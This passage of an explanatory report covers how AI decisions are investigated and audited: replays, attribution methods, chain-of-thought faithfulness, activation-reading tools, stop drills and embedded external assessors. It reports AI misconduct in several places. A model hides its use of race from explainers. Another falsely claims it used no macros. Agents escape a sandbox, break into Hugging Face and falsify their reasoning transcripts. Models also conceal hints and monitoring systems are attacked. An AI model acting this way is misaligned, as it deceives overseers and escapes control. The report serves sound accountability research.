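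Knowing the actual software removes this ambiguity but leaves another problem. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual method favours the word the model originally chose, even if its meaning has changed. In the paper's example, an agent in a game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the altered scene it meets a lion, and option 2 now means facing it. The method makes option 2 more likely, although the original choice was cautious. The paper instead carries over the meaning of the choice, such as caution or courage, but somebody then has to decide which meanings matter. A rerun with the original seed is therefore useful evidence about the night, but it does not directly show what would have happened.

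### Questioning a driving program with logic

Replays test one set of circumstances at a time. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) developed soid, a tool that can answer a what-if question for a whole range of circumstances at once. An investigator uses it to question a program somewhat like a witness under cross-examination, choosing each question based on the previous answers.

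The investigator takes the program's inputs at a critical moment, such as another car's position and turn signal, from its log. The investigator then replaces one of these values with a different value or a range, and specifies the behaviour in question, such as whether the program's own car moves. The tool treats the changed input as an unknown, follows every path the program could take and notes the conditions for each, rather than running the program on one number after another. A line of code that orders oak when fewer than 100 boards remain would have two paths, one for stock below 100 and one for stock of 100 or more.

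Then a solver, a program for reasoning about logical conditions, looks for a value that meets them. To check whether the car would always have moved, the solver searches for an exception. It either finds one, which the investigator can examine, or proves that none exists, which two hundred replays without an exception would not do.

Judson and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way entered a junction because an approaching car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car with different rewards. All three moved into the junction, but for different purposes, which two questions could distinguish:

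| Version | Training | Could a different signal have made it wait? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rewarded for speed, heavily penalised for crashes | Yes | No |
| Impatient | Rewarded only for speed | No | No |
| Pathological | Rewarded mainly for crashes | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

The tool distinguished the three and answered most questions in less than 20 seconds. When the researchers also let the other car's position vary over a continuous range, the number of paths rose from 3 to 19 and each answer took two to five minutes.

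In a second test, a program misjudged a patient's health risk because it expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. The part that classified patients was correct, so examining it alone would not have revealed the fault. The tool analysed the whole program, including the faulty conversion, and established in about four seconds that some other weight would have produced a high-risk result. A similar analysis could have exposed the confusion between pallets and boards if the furniture maker had used conventional code throughout.

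The answers concern only the program's decision. The tool does not model how other drivers would react, so it can prove that the car would have waited but not that everyone would have avoided a crash. The answers are also valid only if the log and code are from the actual event.

Large neural networks are much harder to analyse this way. The tool requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and ranges of decimal numbers already slow it down. Many networks consist of units that are either active or inactive, and each unit can double the number of paths. With 300 units, there could be more paths than atoms in the observable universe, and large models have far more units. Judson and colleagues suggest adding specialised tools for verifying neural networks, but leave this to future research.

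With language models, the question is also harder to state. A turn signal has only a few possible values, but no simple range covers every way of writing a price list without a discount. For an AI agent, the method is better suited to the conventional code around the model. For example, it could prove that the ordering software never sends the supplier a larger quantity than the model proposed.

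## Finding out why the system decided as it did

A replay can show that a particular change would have altered the outcome, but somebody has to suspect that change first. A person refused a loan usually has no particular change to test and wants to know the reasons. An invented loan application shows how the four main ways of looking for those reasons differ.

The applicant earns £28,000 a year, has lived at the same address for one year and asks to borrow £10,000. The lender's model, which was trained on past loans, scores the application 40 out of 100, and the lender refuses any application that scores below 60.

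| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might hear |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Your short time at your address cost you 22.5 points, and your income cost you 17.5. |
| Counterfactual explanation | You would have got the loan with an income of £33,000. |
| The model's stated reasoning | Your income leaves too little room for the repayments. |
| Examination of internal activity | The model had identified you as a recent immigrant when it refused. |

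### Feature attribution

A feature is one item of input, such as income. Feature attribution divides the responsibility for a result among the features. SHAP, a widely used method, compares the applicant with other people. Suppose the comparison is with a typical applicant, who earns £40,000 and has lived at the same address for six years. The model scores every combination of the two people's details:

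| | One year at address | Six years at address |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £28,000 | 40 (refused applicant) | 70 |
| Income of £40,000 | 65 | 80 (typical applicant) |

SHAP starts from the typical applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's details one at a time. If income goes first, the score falls by 10 points for income (80 to 70) and then by 30 for the address (70 to 40). If the address goes first, it falls by 15 for the address and then by 25 for income. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

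income: (10 + 25) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points

address: (15 + 30) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points

These add up to the 40-point difference between the two people. Real versions use many people for comparison. They also rely on shortcuts, because even 12 features can be ordered in about 479 million ways.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the actual application, has the model score them and fits a simple formula to the results. If, close to this application, another £1,000 of income adds 4 points and another year at the address adds only 1, because the model adds few points for time at an address before the third year, LIME would identify income as the main reason, whereas SHAP identified the address. LIME's formula is accurate only near the application. At 4 points per £1,000, it predicts that the £12,000 gap in income is worth 48 points, but the table shows that the higher income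 would have added only 25.

Both methods' calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. If a lender writes "the main reason was your income", the applicant cannot tell from the letter which question the lender asked.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used four attribution methods to explain one model's decision about one person in a standard income dataset. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the decision to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE attributed the largest share to the ninth. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an expert could not determine which is right, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, and there are different ways to summarise how its output responds to its inputs.

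An attribution also covers only the features the model receives. In one medical example, an explanation attributes a patient's disease to age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. Age may well have driven the model's prediction, but a doctor who took it for the cause of the disease would be wrong.

### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

If the lender fears a complaint that its use of addresses disadvantages immigrants, it can keep using SHAP but compare the applicant with people who have also moved within the past year. A typical member of this group earns £40,000 and scores 65, so the gap is now 25 points and income accounts for all of it. The address no longer appears in the explanation, even though the model has not changed.

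Bordt and colleagues base their main argument on this freedom. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for a fault in their own model, where nobody gains from a misleading explanation, from adversarial ones, where the person explaining and the person receiving the explanation want different things. A lender, for example, gains from an explanation that the applicant can't contest. It can produce one without falsifying anything, by choosing the method, the method's settings, the comparison group and, to some extent, the precise shape of the model.

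A system can also be designed to deceive explanation methods. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that used race to make its predictions but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the methods mostly explained the harmless rule.

A regulator could remove much of the lender's freedom by fixing the method and comparison group in advance and having an independent examiner run the calculation. The result would still be one of several defensible ways to divide influence among the inputs, though not one the lender had picked. But an examiner with that much access could also submit altered applications and see how the decision changes. Bordt and colleagues conclude that testing decisions directly is usually better than testing explanations of them. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to the letter a lender writes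 about its own refusal, and much less to an engineer's use of SHAP to decide where to look for a fault.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. A search program tries altered applications and returns one that is close to the original but gets a different result. In a replay, the investigator chooses the change instead.

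Its advantage is that anyone with access to the model can check it. If the lender says an income of £33,000 would have been enough, an examiner can enter that figure and see whether the score reaches 60. The applicant can also learn from it without seeing the model. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, whose proposal Bordt and colleagues discuss, argue that such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it and do better next time.

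The difficulty is that many such statements can be true at once:

- With an income of £33,000, the application would have scored 60.
- With three years at the address, it would have scored 62.
- With a loan of £8,000 instead of £10,000, it would have scored 61.

Somebody has to decide how many pounds of income equal a year at an address or £1,000 of borrowing before one of these changes can be called the smallest, because the model contains no such conversion. Features can also change together, and an application with 12 features has 66 possible pairs. A lender worried about discrimination will presumably send a true letter that mentions income and leaves out the address.

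A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. The applicant might reach £33,000 by taking a job in another town, but moving there would reset their time at their address to zero. The lender might also replace the model before the applicant reapplies. Requiring the lender to give several different counterfactuals would help limit selective disclosure, and letting the applicant test changes to their application on the lender's website would help more.

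### The model's own reasons

Now suppose the lender uses a language model that reads the whole application, including letters and notes from staff. Many current models write out a long chain of thought before giving a shorter final answer. The applicant wants a record of the steps that led to the refusal, but the chain of thought may not be one, because the model might have reached the decision in some other way and written a plausible argument for it.

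Researchers test whether a model's account of its decision is faithful by planting a known influence. In a loan file, they could add the note "the branch manager would turn this one down". If the model approves the loan without the note and refuses it with the note, the note affected the decision, and a faithful account would mention it.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence of disclosure. A model that had learned in training to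 exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's training and family predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that invited agreement with somebody's opinion, like the branch manager's note, 53.9% of the time, less often than most other kinds.

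The most practical finding is that, in a keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A lender that keeps only the final answer would therefore lose much of the evidence. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Whether a model discloses what influenced its answer may also depend on how that influence would look. Young describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

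*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, which real loan files are unlikely to contain. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that contradict each other and support each answer with a different argument. Models that write a chain of thought before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so.

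Stated reasoning is still useful evidence despite these experiments. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Young, argue that a chain of thought can reveal dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal processing. A long plan that a model has to work out in writing is harder to conceal than the influence of a hint. In the loan case, the reasoning is good evidence against the lender if it mentions the branch manager's note, but if it mentions only income, that is weak evidence that the note had no effect, and an investigator should delete the note and run the application again.

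Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

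### Reading the network's internal activity

A language model turns the text of an application into long lists of numbers, called activations, before writing its answer. Interpretability researchers try to decipher these activations. For a long time, their results were hard for outsiders to use because a specialist had to interpret each one.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Since nobody knows what an activation really means, the researchers cannot mark the description right or wrong, but they can measure how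 much of the original the second copy recovers:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means that the description was no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Machine-written descriptions of a model's internal activity can reveal something about a single decision. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate technique, which estimates how strongly internal features affect an output, supported this. The descriptions also contained references to deception, but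 only at the point where the model wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A court might want to draw the same distinction about a human employee, but here it depends on interpreting the descriptions.

In a second case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that automate commands) in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. Its written reasoning did not explain the line, but the descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the task.

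The method can also help trace a fault to its origin. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer. Researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found questions that had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited the descriptions to check that they relate to what the model does. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is better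 evidence than a plausible description alone, but the effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

The descriptions are often wrong in detail. They may include quotes that appear nowhere in the text or name the wrong king from the right dynasty. An investigator can catch these errors by checking the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than specific claims, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several points in the text. They also found that tools that answer direct questions about an activation tend to construct a plausible answer from the question itself, so a leading question such as "did the model think the applicant was an immigrant?" may get a "yes" only because the question suggested it.

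Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which an auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates about 500 tokens of description for each activation. Reading every activation becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens of text, so an investigator has to choose which passages to examine.

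In the loan case, suppose the descriptions repeatedly mention immigration just before the model writes "refuse", while its stated reasoning mentions only income. That would give the investigator a lead, which they could test by removing the details that suggest immigration, leaving the income unchanged and checking whether the refusal rate falls over a few hundred runs. If it does not, the model may have represented the applicant's origin without using it in the decision. The investigator could not get such descriptions from the lender's original scoring model, because it cannot put its activations into words.

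Anthropic's assessment in December was similarly cautious. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Tools that translate a network's internal workings into text are improving, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had also given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025.

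Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence and can now understand most neurons even in very large models. The best-known puzzle was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars for no apparent reason. Cammarata attributes this to a V shape they both have. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain why an applicant was refused. Somebody would still have to find out which neurons affected that decision and how they combined.

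### Using only models that people can read

All of these methods try to recover reasons from a system that does not show them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should instead build models people can read from the start. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the opaque version unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and an applicant cannot know whether theirs is one of them.

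For a loan, the readable alternative could be a scorecard that adds fixed points for income, time at the address and so on. A low income would lower the score by the same number of points whatever the address, so the order of swaps that complicated the SHAP calculation would no longer matter. The lender could print the points in its letter, and the applicant could add them up.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions, including refusals of people who would have repaid. Those people might reasonably prefer a correct decision to a clear explanation of why they were wrongly refused.

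Rudin disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. One model in the paper uses three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using one. This is convincing for credit decisions based on a table of figures. A lender should have to show how much worse its best scorecard performed before it claims to need an opaque model.

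The argument is weaker for tasks where no adequate readable model exists. No existing scorecard can process a letter about an applicant's divorce, and the oak-buying agent would need more than three short rules to process a supplier's email. Rudin suggests readable designs for some image tasks, but for general language tasks the current choice is between an opaque model and no automation.

A firm can often limit the opaque model to one part of the process. A language model could extract the income, address and debts from the applicant's documents, and a scorecard could make the decision. If the model misreads £38,000 as £28,000, the applicant can see the wrong figure in the decision letter and send a payslip. The scorecard ignores anything the model might have learned from the tone of the applicant's letter, but that may be an advantage, since a lender could hardly defend a refusal based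 on tone. A readable rule can still be unfair. A scorecard that deducts points for a recent address may disadvantage immigrants, for example, but they can find the rule and challenge it.

### People give unreliable reasons too

A loan officer's explanation may be no better than a model's. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it could have had an effect. Their behavior closely resembles that of a model that follows a hint and then justifies its answer on other grounds. If courts accept loan officers' accounts of their decisions, it seems inconsistent to demand perfectly faithful explanations from machines.

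A model's account of its decision should not get the same weight as a person's, though the comparison with people is a good reason not to demand perfection. Courts test what people say. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer, compare the answers with old emails and other files, and ask why a similar applicant got the loan. The officer risks punishment for lying under oath, while a language model has no career or liberty to lose. The officer also remembers at least some of the decision. A model questioned the next day generally has only the text somebody gives it, so it may be composing a new explanation from the same record that the investigator is reading.

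Investigators can run a model again, which gives it a different advantage as a source of evidence. They can remove the branch manager's note and repeat the decision 200 times from the same starting point. A loan officer would remember the application from the previous attempts. Prejudice in a model also affects everyone who applies rather than just one officer's customers, which makes it more harmful but easier to detect by comparing thousands of decisions.

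Investigators lose this advantage if they cannot access the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

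METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either, so nobody could rerun it to test the written reasons. Henry found no sign in either organisation's report that anyone had examined the model's internal activity. A loan applicant who complains after the lender has deleted its old model would be in much the same position.

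## Auditing the stop and the record

METR's investigators could not rerun the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and by then it was too late to fix that. A firm can find such gaps earlier if an auditor checks its arrangements before something goes wrong. The auditor has to test in practice whether staff can stop the system within the time budget and whether a stranger can reconstruct a past decision from the decision record, because documents alone can't establish either.

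### The stop drill

In a stop drill, somebody introduces a harmless fault and measures how long it takes to halt the system. For the furniture maker, the auditor connects a copy of the oak-buying agent to a simulated supplier and then takes these steps:

1. Run the agent as hard as in its busiest hour, with several copies working and requests waiting. A stop command that works at once on an idle system may sit in a queue on a busy one.
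2. Without warning the night staff, feed in a warehouse file that counts pallets instead of boards.
3. Start the clock at the first usable sign of trouble and stop it when the last order reaches the simulated supplier. The control panel may display "stopped" while orders already sent are still arriving.
4. Check the fallback state, including half-finished orders and access keys that still work.
5. Have the staff restart the agent, because people who dread the restart will hesitate to press the button.

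Suppose the drill gives these times:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Software sends an alert to the buyer's phone | 20 s |
| Buyer wakes up and opens it | 4 min 10 s |
| Buyer compares the order with the warehouse figure | 50 s |
| Buyer logs in and presses the switch | 1 min 30 s |
| Last order reaches the simulated supplier | 25 s |
| Total | 7 min 15 s |

A faster switch could save at most 25 of the 435 seconds. If the agent placed a 5,000-board order every 30 seconds, each within its hard limit, it would have bought about 70,000 boards before it stopped. The firm therefore needs a limit on the running total much more than it needs a quicker buyer.

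If the stop works in 20 out of 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so one successful drill proves little. The auditor should compare the slowest stop time, not the average, with the time budget, and repeat the drill after major updates. At least one drill should use the live agent, at a quiet hour, because a copy may lack something the live system has, such as the stray access token that the agent at PocketOS found.

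A firm that has never tested its stop procedure doesn't know whether it works or how long it takes. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, specifies a monitor, a gate that blocks forbidden actions and a safe state for AI agents, but acknowledges that the paper reports no working version and no verified delay.

Stopping a decision depends partly on noticing trouble, and outsiders have already tested that ability at two AI companies. METR's *Updates* reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities.

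### The reconstruction drill

In a reconstruction drill, an outside team must work out what happened in one past decision from its record. The team chooses the decision, preferably from a list the firm did not compile, such as the timber supplier's invoices. It may not talk to the firm's staff, because they would fill gaps from memory and may have left by the time a real dispute reaches court. Within a fixed time, say two days, the team writes answers to an investigator's eight questions, from why the agent acted to what changed as a result. It also tries to replay the decision, which quickly shows whether the provider still has the old model.

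The auditor marks each answer as correct, missing or wrong. A wrong answer is worse than a missing one, because it may lead to blaming the wrong party. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that incomplete records can suggest a problem lies where it does not. If the oak record had contained the price list but not the warehouse file, a capable team might have blamed the supplier's discount with some confidence.

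The firm can check the team's account of who did what, and when, against the supplier's and the bank's records. The team's account of why is harder to check, since the real reason for a past decision may be unknown. The firm can instead stage a decision in its test system with a cause it has planted, such as an altered memory note, and keep a description of the change sealed until the team has answered.

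### How many records to check

A drill examines one record closely. To find out how common bad records are, the auditor takes a random sample and checks each for missing fields or disagreement with an outside source. If a share *p* of all records is defective and the auditor checks *n* of them, then

P(finding at least one defective record) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% defective and 300 checked, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Rarer defects require much larger samples:

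| Share of records that are defective | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A sample of 300 records is about as informative for a log of 100,000 as for the 5.3 million records that a busy system can produce in six months. If all 300 are clean, an auditor can conclude only that the defect rate is probably below 1%, so a log of 5.3 million could still contain almost 53,000 bad records.

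The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every defect. If the auditor misses one in five, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 91%. More seriously, a random sample will usually miss the few decisions that matter most. If 200 of the 5.3 million decisions were orders above 5,000 boards, a sample of 300 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor should check all 200 and sample the rest.

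An audit sample cannot include records that are missing from the list it is drawn from. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search had missed a set. Staff found the set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

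Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the search well. A search that misses a quarter of all incidents would still find all four about a third of the time. Planting a few dozen artificial incidents in the transcripts would measure the miss rate much better.

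### Four proposals for what to audit

Researchers disagree about what an auditor should inspect. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) want organisations to prove that they followed the procedure they had declared. Before making any decisions, the organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which keeps the rule secret but prevents the organisation from changing it later. Each decision then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result follows from the committed rule and the person's data without revealing either. If the rule involves a random draw, as in a visa lottery, the organisation also commits to the source of the random numbers, so that officials cannot repeat the draw to favour a friend.

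But a bad rule also passes this test. If the furniture maker had committed to a procedure with no spending cap, the oak order would have arrived with a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues see the proof as a foundation, because an overseer judging whether a rule is lawful must first know that it is the rule in use. Such proofs are still far too slow for language models, so for now the method is better suited to the conventional code around a model, such as the check that blocks orders above 5,000 boards.

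*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit that runs from the first plans to the launch. A team of employees who did not build the system sets the scope, maps the people involved, collects documents, tests the system and weighs the remaining risks before the company decides whether to launch. The audit borrows a technique from aerospace engineering that lists each way a part could fail and the likely consequences. For the oak-buying agent, that list might have included a stock file arriving without a unit.

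These auditors are not independent, because they work for the company they audit, as did the staff who confirmed that Knight Capital's controls worked. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share their employer's interests, but argue that employees can delay a release, whereas outsiders usually arrive after the launch and see less. That is a good reason to use internal auditors before launch, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust their findings. An outsider should therefore repeat part of the work, for example by rechecking 30 of the 300 sampled records.

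Cobbe and colleagues propose "reviewability", an approach derived from how English courts review decisions by public bodies. The auditor examines what both people and software did throughout the process, from commissioning the system to the consequences of its decisions. Many faults lie outside the model. In one Australian case that the paper mentions, an applicant could not find out how a system calculated rental subsidies because the system was another company's intellectual property. A different contract might have removed that obstacle, but explaining the model would not have. The paper also describes "unwitting opacity", which arises when staff do not think to record relevant information.

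A review this broad could give the auditor too many records to examine and collect a lot of private information in one place. Cobbe and colleagues recognise both dangers and argue that firms should record what a particular reader needs, since a court and an engineer need different things. This leaves open who decides what is relevant. Reconstruction drills can help, because they show which missing fields stopped the outside team from reconstructing a decision and which fields no team used.

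Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on outputs alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish several levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, as the furniture maker can.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities of each word.
- **White-box:** the auditor can read the model's weights and activations and retrain it.
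- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees the training data, documentation, code and results of internal tests.

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs learns how it behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try. An auditor with the weights can search systematically for harmful inputs, or briefly retrain the model to check for dangerous abilities it does not normally show. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

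Companies object that deep access could leak trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises, use software that lets them run tests without copying the weights, and accept legal penalties for disclosure. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but they also give the company control over the building, the computers and the auditor's access to both.

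Each method could have found something different before the oak order:

| Proposal | What the auditor inspects | Access needed | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroll and colleagues | Whether decisions followed the declared rule | Commitments and proofs | The agent bypassed a declared cap |
| Raji and colleagues | Development up to launch | That of an employee | Nobody had tested a file without units |
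| Cobbe and colleagues | The whole process, including people's decisions | Technical and organisational records | The owner granted an account with no cap |
| Casper and colleagues | The model beyond its outputs | Weights, data and documents | A bulk discount makes very large orders more likely |

Reviewability is the most useful of these for a firm that buys its agent from a provider, because the missing cap was the easiest fault to find and the firm already had the evidence. Only the provider, or an auditor to whom it gives access, could do what Casper and colleagues recommend.

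### Auditing the paperwork only

Some outside reviews of AI companies examine only what the company has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

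In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the sample was too small to show much. METR agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A reader who saw only the verdict would have missed the more useful finding about the quality of the evidence.

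A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers worked on it for about one day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell how widely Google would use the model internally, whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether the company had relied on the safety case when it released the model.

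The reviewers still found a weak premise. The case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They pointed to Knight Capital, where a faulty update caused the losses and nobody was hiding anything. A document review can test the logic of an argument, but it cannot establish that a stop button works or that a log is complete, so a firm with excellent documents could fail both drills.

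### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026; French for "Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic").

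In November OpenAI announced four assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms of Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* differ from those of METR's recent study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, whose staffing Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes:

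| Assessor | Staff and time | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Equal to about 2.5 full-time staff, for eleven weeks | About 15 interviews and internal data on tests, computing, staffing and AI use | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, for four months | Training, evaluation and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | May explain the conditions and limits of its work |
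| Transluce at OpenAI | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors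 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

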